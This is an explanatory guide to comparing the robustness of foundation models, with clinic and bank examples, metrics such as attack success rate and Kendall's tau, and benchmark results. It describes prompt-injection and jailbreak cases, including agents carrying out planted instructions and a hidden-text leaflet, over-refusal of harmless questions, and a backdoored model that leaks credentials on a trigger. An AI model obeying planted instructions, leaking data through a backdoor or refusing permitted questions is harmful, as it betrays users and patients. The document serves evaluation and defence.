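# How to compare the robustness of foundation models and choose the safest one for a given use

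## What a robustness comparison measures

A robustness comparison measures how far each of several foundation models keeps behaving correctly and safely when its input is damaged or hostile. It puts the models through the same tests, with ordinary, damaged and hostile inputs, and records how often each model fails and in what way. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that many different applications build on. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term, using the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished by itself and serves as the common base for more specialised systems. The language models behind chatbots and coding assistants are the most familiar examples, but the term also covers models of images and other data.

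A hospital or bank that wants a foundation model rarely trains its own because training costs too much. Developers often sell access to a finished model without releasing the model itself. Bommasani and colleagues stressed that every application built on a model inherits its flaws. Those flaws may remain even if the buyer can retrain the model. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) warned that the largest models were becoming too large for most researchers to remove inherited flaws. The buyer can add filters and instructions, but much of the application's safety depends on which model the buyer picks.

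### Clean, degraded and adversarial inputs

Suppose a clinic uses a model to draft replies to patients' messages. A clean input is an ordinary message, such as a patient asking in full sentences whether ibuprofen is safe to take with lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. A degraded input might be the same question typed in a hurry on a phone, with the drug accidentally spelt "lisinoprl" and half a sentence missing. An adversarial input is one that somebody has written or altered to make the model fail, such as a message from a patient who poses as a clinic nurse to get an early opioid refill.

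The text alone does not always show whether an input is degraded or adversarial. AdvGLUE, an adversarial test set that Wang and colleagues used, includes sentences altered only by a typing error, such as "oriignal" for "original". A tired patient may send nearly the same text as an attacker, but the patient's error is random, whereas the attacker can try a thousand errors and keep the one that changes the model's answer.

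The usual mathematics captures this as the difference between an average and a worst case. Write ℓ(f(x), y) for the size of the error that model f makes on input x when the right answer is y. For unfamiliar conditions, of which degraded inputs are one kind, the quantity of interest is the average error over all the conditions e that the application may meet:

E<sub>e</sub> E<sub>(x,y) from e</sub> ℓ(f(x), y)

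For adversarial inputs, the evaluator takes each input and looks for the change δ that does the most damage, within some limit ε on the size of the change, and only then averages:

E<sub>(x,y)</sub> max<sub>|δ| ≤ ε</sub> ℓ(f(x + δ), y)

A model can have a small average error and a very bad worst case. With images, the limit on an attacker's changes, ε, can be a number, such as how much each pixel's value may change. Written messages have no such natural limit, so evaluators of language models instead fix the tries, time, money and access that the attacker gets, which together are called the attack budget.

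### Wrong answers, jailbreaks and prompt injections

Suppose the clinic's model tells the patient that taking ibuprofen with lisinopril carries no risk. That is a wrong answer, because the combination can strain the kidneys, and it can happen on any input, including a clean one. If the false nurse gets the opioid refill, the failure is a jailbreak, in which a user gets the model to comply with a request it should refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider attacks the user by planting instructions in material the model reads. For example, a patient unknowingly forwards a supplement seller's leaflet with an instruction to recommend the seller's pills hidden in white text on a white background, and the model recommends them.

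People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. Willison (2024), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", complained of repeatedly seeing it used to mean jailbreaking. Willison also pointed out that *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies jailbreaking under direct prompt injection. A buyer who reads that a model "resists prompt injection" should therefore check which of the two the evaluator tested.

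The distinction matters because a model can be good at avoiding one failure and bad at avoiding another. Answering correctly takes knowledge and careful reading, resisting a jailbreak takes recognising a disguised harmful request, and resisting an injection takes keeping track of whose instructions count. For example, *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 long computer tasks, such as debugging or setting up software, with hostile instructions planted in the files and program outputs that the models would read. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, the highest rate of any model, but it also carried out the planted instructions in 26.3% of them. It often treated those instructions as one more step of the job. The smaller GPT-5-Nano completed only 63.3% of the tasks and followed the planted instructions in 8.4% of the attacks.

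Those hijacking rates come from another model acting as judge, which tended to miss some compromises. Automatic checks for concrete traces, such as stolen files, showed a similar gap, with rates of 25.8% and 5.6%. Weaker models are not necessarily safer. GPT-4o-mini, also small, had a hijacking rate of 33.8%, while the newer GPT-5.4 had a rate of 12.6% and completed nearly as many tasks as GPT-5. Refusal training didn't help much, since no model openly refused in more than 1% of runs. A planted instruction to copy a file doesn't resemble the requests that models have learned to refuse.

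Truthfulness and refusal come apart too. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected the responses of 192 models to eight safety benchmarks and looked for the smallest number of underlying traits that would account for the scores. A single "safety" trait explained 47% of the variation between models. Three traits, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. The correlation between refusal strictness and truthfulness was 0.01, which is to say that knowing how strictly a model refuses gives no clue to how truthfully it answers. (The label "truthfulness" is a little loose, since one set of harmful requests also fell under it.)

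Even refusing harmful requests takes more than one skill. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) tested models on plain harmful requests and then on the same kinds of request inside jailbreaks. It reports that Meta's Llama models looked robust on the plain requests, but their failures rose several-fold or more under jailbreaks, while Anthropic's Claude models remained robust. The ranking of the models changed substantially between the two tests.

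### The basic measures

Robustness comparisons rely mainly on four measures. Clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs that the model answers correctly. Accuracy on degraded inputs is the share it answers correctly after the evaluator has damaged them, and the difference between the two shows how much the damage reduces accuracy. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack goals that a judge finds were achieved within a stated number of tries. The judge may be a person, a program or another model. Wrongful refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

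A comparison needs to include the wrongful refusal rate because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. In the clinic, a parent who asks how many paracetamol tablets would endanger a toddler needs a quick answer, and a model that refuses the question as one about poisoning will fail that parent. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models that refused more of the harmful requests on two widely used benchmarks also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The correlations between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones were between −0.67 and −0.77.

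Attack success rate is the hardest of the four to interpret, because it depends on what the evaluator divides by. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models, all of them now superseded. The organisers divided successful attacks by all attempts and got 0.5% for the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, and 8.5% for the least robust, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates are far higher when counted by goal. Attackers achieved 13 of 37 goals (35%) at least once against Claude Opus 4.5, in about 12,000 attempts, and all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, in nearly 20,000. Both ways of counting are legitimate. The rate per attempt suits a clinic worried about occasional opportunists, and the rate per goal suits one facing a persistent attacker. A per-attempt rate from one report cannot be compared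 directly with a per-goal rate from another.

A low rate can also result from how the test was run. The lowest hijacking rate that Nguyen and colleagues recorded, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, came from runs that a spending cap had cut short, and they warn against reading it as robustness.

### Kendall's tau

Each measure ranks the candidates, and the buyer will want to know whether two rankings agree. The figures below, for four models the clinic might consider, are invented.

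| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on degraded inputs | Attack success rate | Wrongful refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 84% | 20% | 2% |
| B | 92% | 88% | 8% | 9% |
| C | 90% | 81% | 12% | 5% |
| D | 87% | 79% | 31% | 1% |

Kendall's tau (τ) measures how closely two rankings of models agree. It is the share of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that are in opposite orders. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed rankings. With n models there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four models give six pairs.

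Clean accuracy ranks the models A, B, C, D. Attack success rate, where lower is better, ranks them B, C, A, D. The two rankings disagree about A and B and about A and C, but agree on the other four pairs, so τ = 4/6 − 2/6 = 0.33. Between clean accuracy and accuracy on degraded inputs, only the order of A and B is reversed, so τ = 5/6 − 1/6 = 0.67. The rankings by attack success rate and wrongful refusal rate disagree on all six pairs, so τ = −1. In this made-up group, every model that resists attack better than another also refuses more harmless questions.

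Tau gives every pair of models equal weight, but some pairs matter more to a buyer. If C and D had changed places on degraded inputs instead of A and B, τ would still be 0.67, but the clinic's first choice would not have changed. Tau is also coarse with so few models. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, and four of those rankings give a τ of 0.67 or more against any fixed ranking, so two unrelated tests would agree at least that well one time in six.

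Published comparisons use tau this way. *SSP-Bench* (2026) ranks models on a fixed set of refusal tests and again on a changing set, and reports a tau of 0.670 between the two rankings. If there were no ties, about five in six pairs of models were in the same order in both. The agreement almost disappeared when the fixed set also included content moderation tests, because models such as GPT-4o did well at moderation and poorly at refusal, and averaging the two scores hid the difference.

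A related number, Kendall's W, measures agreement among more than two rankings, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on four benchmarks covering misuse by the user, prompt injection and breaking rules in pursuit of a goal. W was 0.10, about what chance would produce. The sample is small, and a larger one might reveal some weak agreement, but the agreement would have to be much stronger before a buyer could use the ranking on one kind of failure to predict the ranking on another.

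### How these comparisons developed

Researchers worked out the method on image classifiers. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, released ImageNet-C, a set of test images with noise, blur and other everyday damage but no worst-case attacks. They found that one defence that attackers had already beaten still gave substantial protection against ordinary disturbances. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites earlier work proving that a network can also withstand random noise and remain open to attack. Early in 2023, Wang and colleagues tested ChatGPT both on existing adversarial texts and on unfamiliar product reviews and medical cases. ChatGPT had the lowest attack success rate of ten models on all six adversarial classification sets. It still failed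 on 39.9% of altered sentences when asked whether they were positive or negative, where random guessing would fail on 50%. On 100 diagnosis cases it scored 20.2 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, against 4.0 for guessing. These results describe the version of 13 February 2023, so they don't apply to choosing a model today.

By 2024, evaluators had applied only 12 of the 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018 to the leading models, according to a survey cited by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues in *HELM Safety*. To make testing more uniform, *HELM Safety* ran 24 models through the same five benchmarks, including HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and XSTest, which pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe lookalikes. AIMS's *HarmBench* and AIMS's *XSTest*, two pages in a Stanford catalogue of test results, now mark both benchmarks as saturated,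 meaning that most models do too well on them for the scores to separate the models. HELM also sent the HarmBench requests to the models directly, without the original's 16 attack methods, so its scores measure refusal of plain requests, not resistance to jailbreaks. HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* ended new evaluations on its leaderboards on 1 June 2026. Newer public rankings measure other things, such as the cost of jailbreaking a model, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), and the safety practices of whole companies, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*.

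## Describing the use before testing

Before running any tests, an evaluator has to specify what the model will do and for whom. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework* (2025) gives the example of invented facts, which are a serious risk when a model summarises web search results but may not matter when it brainstorms for creative writing. A model that often invents facts could therefore be a good choice for brainstorming even if it is a poor one for summarising.

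The evaluator writes these decisions down in a test specification. It records who sends the inputs, what they look like and how they get damaged. It also records who might attack and through which channel, which failures matter, and how severe each one is. A clinic can't just use a public medical benchmark instead. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which presents a system for grading medical answers, cites one study showing that standard benchmarks contain too few questions like those patients ask. It cites another in which physicians found 5% to 13% of chatbot answers to real patients' questions unsafe.

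### Threats and priorities

*Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to write specifications for models trained on health records, scans and other medical data. Each item pairs a kind of damage with a measure of performance that must remain acceptable despite it. For the clinic, one item might pair misspelt drug names with the share of dangerous drug combinations that the model detects.

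A robustness test can define the damage to inputs in two ways. A threat-based test looks for the worst case among input changes no larger than a limit, ε. A priority-based test starts from faults the task is likely to produce, whatever their size.

Xian and colleagues illustrate both with a model that reads health records. The threat-based version limits the edit distance, which is the number of characters someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The priority-based version misspells medical terms or substitutes one for another.

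Edit distance, the number of character edits between two texts, is a poor guide to clinical importance. Inserting one zero turns "5 mg" into "50 mg". Replacing three letters turns hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, into hydralazine, a blood-pressure drug. Replacing "furosemide" with "my water tablet" takes many more edits, yet a patient may mean the same thing by both. A limit of three edits would therefore allow the two dangerous changes and exclude the harmless one. It would also cause grading errors, because a test that requires the same answer before and after a change would penalize a model for correctly changing its answer when the dose rises tenfold.

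The other example is a model that reads brain MRI scans. Here the threat-based version limits the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixels. Suppose a scan has 256 × 256 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Brightening every pixel by 0.01, which hardly anyone would notice, gives a distance of √(65,536 × 0.01²) = 2.56. Turning six black pixels white gives √6, or about 2.45, so the barely noticeable change is larger by this measure. The priority-based version instead applies common distortions of the organ and common imaging faults, such as blur from patient movement.

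The two approaches overlap, since a one-letter misspelling is both a small edit and a realistic fault. Xian and colleagues prefer to start from priorities, and for efficiency they consider it sufficient to test the faults that people commonly anticipate. Threat-based tests can yield statistical guarantees, but the guarantees may cover inputs that never occur in practice.

That is reasonable for accidents but much less so for attacks, because an attacker looks for faults that nobody anticipated. Their own sample specification for a pharmacy chatbot lists nine conditions, including conversations of up to 12 turns, missing patient information, typing errors and drugs that don't exist. One condition requires the chatbot to refuse requests for prescription drugs, which would stop a crude attempt at misuse, but none describes an attacker or mentions prompt injection. A clinic should add a separate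 description of its possible attackers.

The sample specifications define when a refusal is correct. An assistant that drafts MRI reports must handle scanners from the top four manufacturers and comparisons of up to five images, but it may refuse if the image quality is too low or the picture doesn't resemble human anatomy. Without such a rule, graders could disagree about whether refusing a blurred scan is a failure or good judgement.

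Few developers had tested their models this way. Xian and colleagues looked at more than 50 published biomedical models and found no robustness tests for 31.4% of them. The most common evidence, for 33.3%, was consistent performance across several datasets. This evidence is weak because it is generally unclear how the datasets are related. For example, two hospitals' scans may come from the same make of scanner. Developers had tested only 9.8% of the models on data from an outside site, 5.9% on deliberately shifted data and 3.9% on synthetic data. These percentages fit a sample of 51, so the last two figures would represent three models and two models. The survey covers specialised medical models up to early 2025, so it doesn't show how thoroughly developers test the general-purpose models that a clinic might buy now.

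### The Enterprise Model Risk Taxonomy

Evaluators who list possible failures from scratch will forget some, so a published list of risks helps. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced one on 1 December, the Enterprise Model Risk Taxonomy, which the benchmarking company developed with NVIDIA and Microsoft. It covers the same five areas as NVIDIA and Microsoft's October guidance on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the guidance divides these areas into 30 narrower risks.

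Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index alongside the taxonomy, which scores models on refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The first version covers only part of the taxonomy:

| Risk area | Examples in the taxonomy | Covered by the first index |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Help with hacking, malicious use of tools, extraction of the model's safety policy | Help with hacking |
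| Data protection | Disclosure of personal data or training data, theft of the model | None |
| Content | Self-harm, child safety, weapons of mass destruction and explosives, sexual imagery made without consent | All except sexual imagery |
| Human-AI interaction | Deception, manipulative design, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | None |
| Bias | Profiling, marginalisation | None |

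Artificial Analysis chose harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response to them is a matter of judgement, and it left out data privacy because that depends so much on context. It plans to add these areas later.

The choice makes sense for a public ranking. Nearly everyone agrees that a model shouldn't help to build a nerve agent, so every buyer can use the same answer key. But a clinic's patients are more likely to ask about test results, which the assistant should explain to the patient but withhold from the patient's former husband. To grade the reply, an evaluator has to know who is asking and what the patient has agreed to share, and a general test can't provide that information.

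Even when the index covers a risk that matters to a clinic, it may measure the wrong response. A model that refuses to describe suicide methods does well on a refusal test, but a suicidal patient who writes to the clinic also needs the assistant to alert someone.

For a bank, the most important omission may be profiling, in which a model scores or sorts people by guessed traits such as religion or national origin. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) identifies hiring, lending and insurance as the decisions where profiling matters most. Scale, which supplies training data and tests, wrote 260 profiling requests and a lawful version of each. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt at first declined only 8% of the profiling requests. After extra training it declined 59% and still completed 99.8% of the lawful versions. Scale built the test and did the extra training, which might have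 inflated the result, but the model also declined 54% of profiling requests in two areas the training left out.

Evaluators can test a matter of judgement once someone has written down a rule for it. A bank can decide which facts its loan officers may use, and then check whether the model's decision changes when only the applicant's name is changed. Scale's test includes a check of this kind. The bank can't easily leave that choice of facts to a public index, and a good score on the index doesn't measure how the model would treat the bank's applicants.

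### A specification for patient messages

Suppose the clinic's message assistant also reads any records that patients attach. A nurse checks each draft before sending it, and the assistant can't prescribe or book anything. Its inputs come from patients, relatives writing for them, and the people who wrote the attached records, whom the clinic may never have dealt with.

Patients use such messages mainly to ask questions, request refills and follow up on laboratory results, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*. With attachments added, that gives four types of input:

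| Input | Everyday faults | What the assistant must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Question about a symptom or medicine | Misspelt drug name, clumsy machine translation | Identify the drug, or ask which one the patient means |
| Refill request | Worrying symptom mentioned in passing | Flag the symptom to the nurse |
| Question about a test result | Missing unit, wrongly copied number | Check the figure against the record |
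| Attached record | Cropped photograph, old medication list, page from another patient's file | Point out the gap or conflict before relying on the record |

The evaluator should find these faults by reading a sample of the clinic's past messages, since messages invented by staff tend to be tidier than those patients write. The evaluator should also test whether rewording a question changes the answer. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested a model on questions about patients' records, each asked in two equivalent wordings. In 38 of 1,664 pairs, one answer was right and the other wrong. The clinic should use the same method but disregard that rate, because the model tested, Llama-3.1-70B, is now old.

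Missing information needs its own tests because a model may answer as if nothing were missing. Scale AI found that another NVIDIA model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, pointed out a missing fact 86% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 37% of the time when it didn't. The specification should record whether the clinic will pay for this reasoning.

The first attacker has got into a patient's account and wants an opioid refill or private details from the record. This attacker uses the message box, sees the replies and can try again with a better story. The second is the supplement seller with the doctored leaflet, who attacks through the attachment. The seller normally never sees a reply, but can practise beforehand on any public chatbot that uses the same model. A test that puts hostile text only in the message box would miss the seller's attack. The formal threat model covers how many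 tries each attacker gets and what each knows about the system.

An attachment can also mislead the assistant without any attacker, for example if it lists a drug that the patient stopped taking years ago. In *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026), clinicians reviewed 89 tasks in which strong models read a medical case containing planted misinformation. In 34 of them (38.2%), the model accepted the misinformation and gave a wrong answer that could have caused serious harm. Most patients' records may contain nothing so misleading, but the rate is high enough to justify testing the assistant on records with honest mistakes as well as on malicious leaflets.

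The clinic then ranks the failures by the harm each could do if nobody caught it. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* offers a model for this. In that pilot, physicians who found an error in an AI-written note rated its potential for harm from 0 to 5, on the assumption that it stayed uncorrected. For the message assistant, a reasonable order from worst to mildest is:

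1. **The assistant misses an emergency.** A patient asks for a refill and mentions chest tightness, and the draft deals only with the refill. The patient could die.
2. **The assistant gives unsafe treatment advice.** It states a wrong dose, overlooks a dangerous combination or recommends the seller's pills. The patient could be badly hurt, though often with more time for somebody to notice.
3. **The assistant reveals private information to the wrong person.** The clinic can't take the information back.
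4. **The assistant refuses a harmless question.** The nurse has to write the reply, and the patient waits longer.

Missed emergencies come first partly because models often fail by leaving something out. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested AI systems on medical consultation cases and found potentially severe errors, most of them omissions, in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Omissions may also be harder for the nurse to catch than wrong sentences, because the nurse has to think of what is missing.

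The order of this list depends on a nurse reading every message, which means a refusal mostly wastes time. If the assistant replied to patients directly, a refusal could leave an urgent message unanswered and would belong much higher on the list. *First, do NOHARM* found that doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of its cases, more than with any of the models. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* recommends that a clinician review and edit every draft, and *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that nearly all drafts in real pilots needed editing.

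People could disagree about the middle of the list. For example, if the person using the patient's account is a violent former partner, revealing a new address may be worse than giving a wrong dose. The clinic's staff should settle such questions before seeing any results, or they may be tempted to choose the order that favours the model they already like. The clinic can design tests with only a ranking, and needs numerical weights only when choosing a model.

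Each entry can now become a test. For the first failure, the evaluator writes refill requests that mention an urgent symptom, makes a copy of each with typing errors, and counts how many drafts flag the symptom in each set. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* recommends running such tests in an environment isolated from the live records, so that a faulty assistant can't damage them.

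### What a specification can miss

Faults often occur together in real use. A patient may write in a second language and attach a cropped photograph of an outdated medication list. If a specification lists ten faults that can each be present or absent, there are 45 possible pairs and 1,024 possible combinations, counting the one with no faults. No clinic will test them all, but it can test the pairs that appear most often in its past messages. A model that handles each fault alone may still fail on an untested combination.

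A specification that relies on an average can also hide a badly served group. Suppose 10% of the clinic's patients write in a second language, and the assistant misses urgent symptoms in 20% of their messages but only 2% of everyone else's. The overall rate is 3.8%, which looks tolerable. Xian and colleagues recommend measuring the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups, but the evaluator can do that only for groups named in the specification or identifiable in the data.

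Some failures come from tampering with the model itself. Markovic reports that ProjectDiscovery, a security company, hid a backdoor in a small open-weight model. When the model ran inside a coding tool and its input contained a secret trigger, it leaked the project's credentials. Tests built from ordinary messages would almost certainly not contain the trigger. Microsoft and NVIDIA therefore advise buyers to check a model's origin before testing its behaviour, using a cryptographic signature to confirm that the file matches the one its developer published. If the developer supplied no signature, the buyer should record the model's integrity as an open risk.

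Xian and colleagues suggest using the specification as a template for reporting failures once the model is in use, to cover faults that nobody foresaw. A nurse who corrects a draft would note which entry the error falls under. If it fits none, the clinic would add an entry before it next compares models.

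## Testing with clean and degraded inputs

The clinic's specification lists the everyday input faults that its message assistant must handle. An evaluator collects ordinary inputs with known right answers, adds these faults to a copy of each, and gives both versions to every candidate model. Since nothing else differs between the two versions, the evaluator can attribute any drop in accuracy to the faults.

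### Building a degraded test set

Which faults are realistic depends on how people produce the input. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) adds typing errors to invented notes by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one close to it on the keyboard, dropping letters and doubling spaces. Each fictional staff member has their own typo rate, so some type badly throughout a patient's record. Other faults are specific to one setting. *Performance Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Assisting Pathology Report Writing* (2026) describes a test on Japanese reports that includes kanji conversion errors, in which the software turns what someone typed into the wrong characters. An English typo generator would not produce these errors, or those that occur when a phone's autocorrect changes a drug name into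 an ordinary word.

Real variation is a better test than simulated damage when the evaluator can get suitable data. PathoROB, a benchmark from *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), uses tissue images from 34 medical centres with different stains, scanners and laboratory methods. According to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), it measures whether a model's internal representation groups images by their biology or by the centre they came from. The drawback is that evaluators can't control the size of real variation, for example by doubling the difference between two scanners to see what happens.

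The next step with simulated faults is to set severity levels. Testing only the strongest level is unsafe, because a model that passes may still fail on milder damage. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) altered images in 49 ways, most of them at three strengths, for a total of 133 settings. Heavy darkening lowered nine models' scores on a set of visual questions by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while mild "glass blur", which scrambles nearby pixels, lowered them by 8.1. Mild glass blur sometimes did more harm than strong glass blur. *RAGStress* (2026), which tests models on corrupted reference documents, reports a similar effect with text. Moderate contradictions can do more damage than obvious ones, perhaps because a model is more likely to detect the obvious ones.

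The evaluator could choose sensible levels of degradation from the clinic's own past messages by counting the errors per hundred words in a typical message and in the worst 5% of messages, then testing at both rates.

The next step is to check that changing the input hasn't changed the correct answer. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this unusually carefully in *Sense and Sensitivity*. They had GPT-4o rewrite patient cases, for example in a more emotional or more anxious tone, and asked five models whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. Three physicians judged each version of a case, and no physician saw more than one version of the same case. The researchers then repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority recommendation had stayed the same. DeepSeek-R1-32B still lost 14.2 points of accuracy on average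 and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0, compared with 3.6 for GPT-4o and 1.3 for MedGemma-27B, Google's medical model.

The physicians' accuracy changed by only 0.8 points on these cases, but this makes them look more robust than they are, because the selection had removed every case on which their majority recommendation changed. An unchanged yes-or-no recommendation also doesn't prove that two texts are medically equivalent, as Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the check removes the worst grading errors. When a fault changes the right answer, the evaluator should write a new answer or drop the item.

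Every model has to answer the same clean and degraded items, with the same instructions and settings. Testing many kinds of degradation gets expensive. Saxena and colleagues needed 135 runs of 869 questions to cover clean images, missing images and the 133 alterations. That is about 117,000 answers per model, even after they had cut the question set to a fifth of its original size.

Matched items also let the evaluator see changes that average accuracy doesn't show. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes how stronger damage can move some wrong answers towards the right one while making a larger number of right answers wrong. Suppose damage turns 14 right answers in 100 wrong and 4 wrong answers right. Accuracy falls by 10 points, but 18 answers changed, and the four that became right by luck are not evidence of skill.

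### Measures of degradation

Write C for a model's accuracy on clean inputs and D for its accuracy on degraded ones. The two simplest measures are:

absolute drop = C − D

relative drop = (C − D) / C

Mean corruption error (mCE), which Hendrycks and Dietterich used with ImageNet-C, compares a model's mistakes with those of a fixed reference model. For each kind of fault k, the evaluator adds up the model's error rates E over all severities s, divides by the same sum for the reference model, and then averages over the K kinds of fault:

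mCE = (1/K) Σ<sub>k</sub> [ Σ<sub>s</sub> E<sub>k,s</sub>(model) / Σ<sub>s</sub> E<sub>k,s</sub>(reference) ]

Effective robustness is the accuracy on degraded inputs beyond what clean accuracy predicts. The evaluator fits a line or curve β to the results of many other models and subtracts its prediction:

effective robustness = D − β(C)

These measures can rank two models differently. Suppose degraded inputs lower model A's accuracy from 90% to 72% and model B's from 80% to 70%. To calculate mCE, suppose there is one kind of fault at one severity, and the reference model gets 40% of the degraded items wrong. To calculate effective robustness, suppose other models typically lose 12 percentage points.

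| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on degraded inputs | 72% | 70% | A |
| Absolute drop | 18 points | 10 points | B |
| Relative drop | 20% | 12.5% | B |
| Mean corruption error | 0.70 | 0.75 | A |
| Effective robustness | −6 points | +2 points | B |

If the clinic expects faults like those in the test, and the two models' mistakes are equally harmful, it should choose A, which is more accurate on both clean and degraded messages and therefore on any mixture of the two. B's smaller drop in accuracy matters if real faults may be worse than the tested ones. If each model's accuracy kept falling at its tested rate, both would reach 67.5% when the damage was 1.25 times as severe as in the test, and B would be more accurate beyond that. But accuracy may not fall in a straight line, so the clinic would do better to test at the higher severity than to extrapolate.

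Relative drop also understates the loss when a model can score by guessing. On yes-or-no questions, a model that has lost all useful information still scores about 50%. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) therefore uses the share of above-chance performance that a model retains, R = 100 × (D − c)/(C − c), where C is accuracy on clean inputs, D is accuracy on degraded inputs and c is the accuracy of guessing. With c at 50%, A retains 55% and B retains 67%, so their losses of 45% and 33% are far larger than their relative drops.

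Ratios also exaggerate losses for models that have very little error on clean inputs. In *TS-Fault*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models that forecast series such as electricity use. Faults raised the squared error of N-BEATS and FEDformer by similar amounts (21.1 and 23.2). But as a multiple of clean error, N-BEATS looked more than twice as fragile (54.6 against 22.6), mainly because its clean error was less than half of FEDformer's.

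A small drop in accuracy can be a sign of a bad model. On a set of hard, university-level questions with images, Saxena and colleagues divided each model's drop by the accuracy it gained from seeing the image. Qwen3-VL-4B ranked best of nine on this measure, with a slightly negative loss, but only sixth on mCE. It answered 31.5% of the questions correctly with the image and about 24% without it, so it had little accuracy to lose when the image was damaged.

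### DeepBench

An evaluator who doesn't know a field well may struggle to list the image faults that occur in it, and labelling test images is slow. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepBench, software that addresses both problems. The user describes the application in a few sentences, for example grading arthritis from frontal knee X-rays. DeepBench passes this description to a language model, by default GPT-4o, with a fixed menu of corruptions such as blur, noise, rotation, shadow and rain. The model picks the relevant corruptions and explains each choice. DeepBench then applies them to the images at several strengths.

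To see whether the choices were stable, Koddenbrock and colleagues repeated the request ten times for each of six domains and kept the corruptions chosen in a majority of runs. They also wrote rules for obvious cases, such as requiring rain for driving and forbidding it for medical images. GPT-4o satisfied all of them. Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues later tested eleven language models in *Domain-Specific Robustness Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, and only GPT-4o and two Llama models broke none of the rules.

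These rules catch absurd choices, but they don't show whether the chosen faults are the ones that cause trouble in practice. The prompt asks for "augmentation recommendations", meaning ways to vary images when training a model, so GPT-4o justified mirroring faces as a way "to increase dataset diversity", although few cameras mirror faces by accident. A user should instead ask which faults occur in the setting and have someone who works there correct the list.

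To score models without labels, DeepBench compares each model's answer on a damaged image with its own answer on the clean one. The label flip probability for an image x is the share of its K damaged versions x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>K</sub> on which the answer changes:

FP(x) = (1/K) Σ<sub>k</sub> [f(x<sub>k</sub>) ≠ f(x)]

The bracket equals 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they match. The measure covers stability but not correctness, so a model that calls every object a car gets a perfect score.

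The 2025 study compared OpenAI's CLIP and Google's SigLIP and ALIGN, three models that classify an image by finding the text label that fits it best. It covered driving, manufacturing, satellite images, facial expressions, food photographs, and medicine. The medical task, called "MedicalDiagnosis" in the results, was easier than diagnosis because the models only had to identify which of eight kinds of image they were given, such as a chest X-ray or a mammogram.

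CLIP had the lowest mCE in all six domains, but the results for driving show how much the choice of measure matters. Here accuracy is averaged over the types of object, and the other columns are relative to CLIP, with lower values better:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Mean corruption error | Drop relative to CLIP's | Flip rate relative to CLIP's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | 86% | 1.05 | 10.39 | 0.91 |
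| SigLIP | 80% | 1.09 | 5.94 | 0.88 |
| CLIP | 74% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ALIGN performs best on clean images, CLIP has the lowest mean corruption error (mCE), and SigLIP has the lowest flip rate. Ranking the models by mCE gives the exact opposite order to ranking them by flip rate, although the differences are small. This is probably partly because CLIP already made more mistakes, and a change from one wrong answer to another counts as a flip without lowering accuracy. ALIGN's drop is more than ten times CLIP's, but the gap is smaller than that ratio suggests, since the ratio can be large just because CLIP lost very little.

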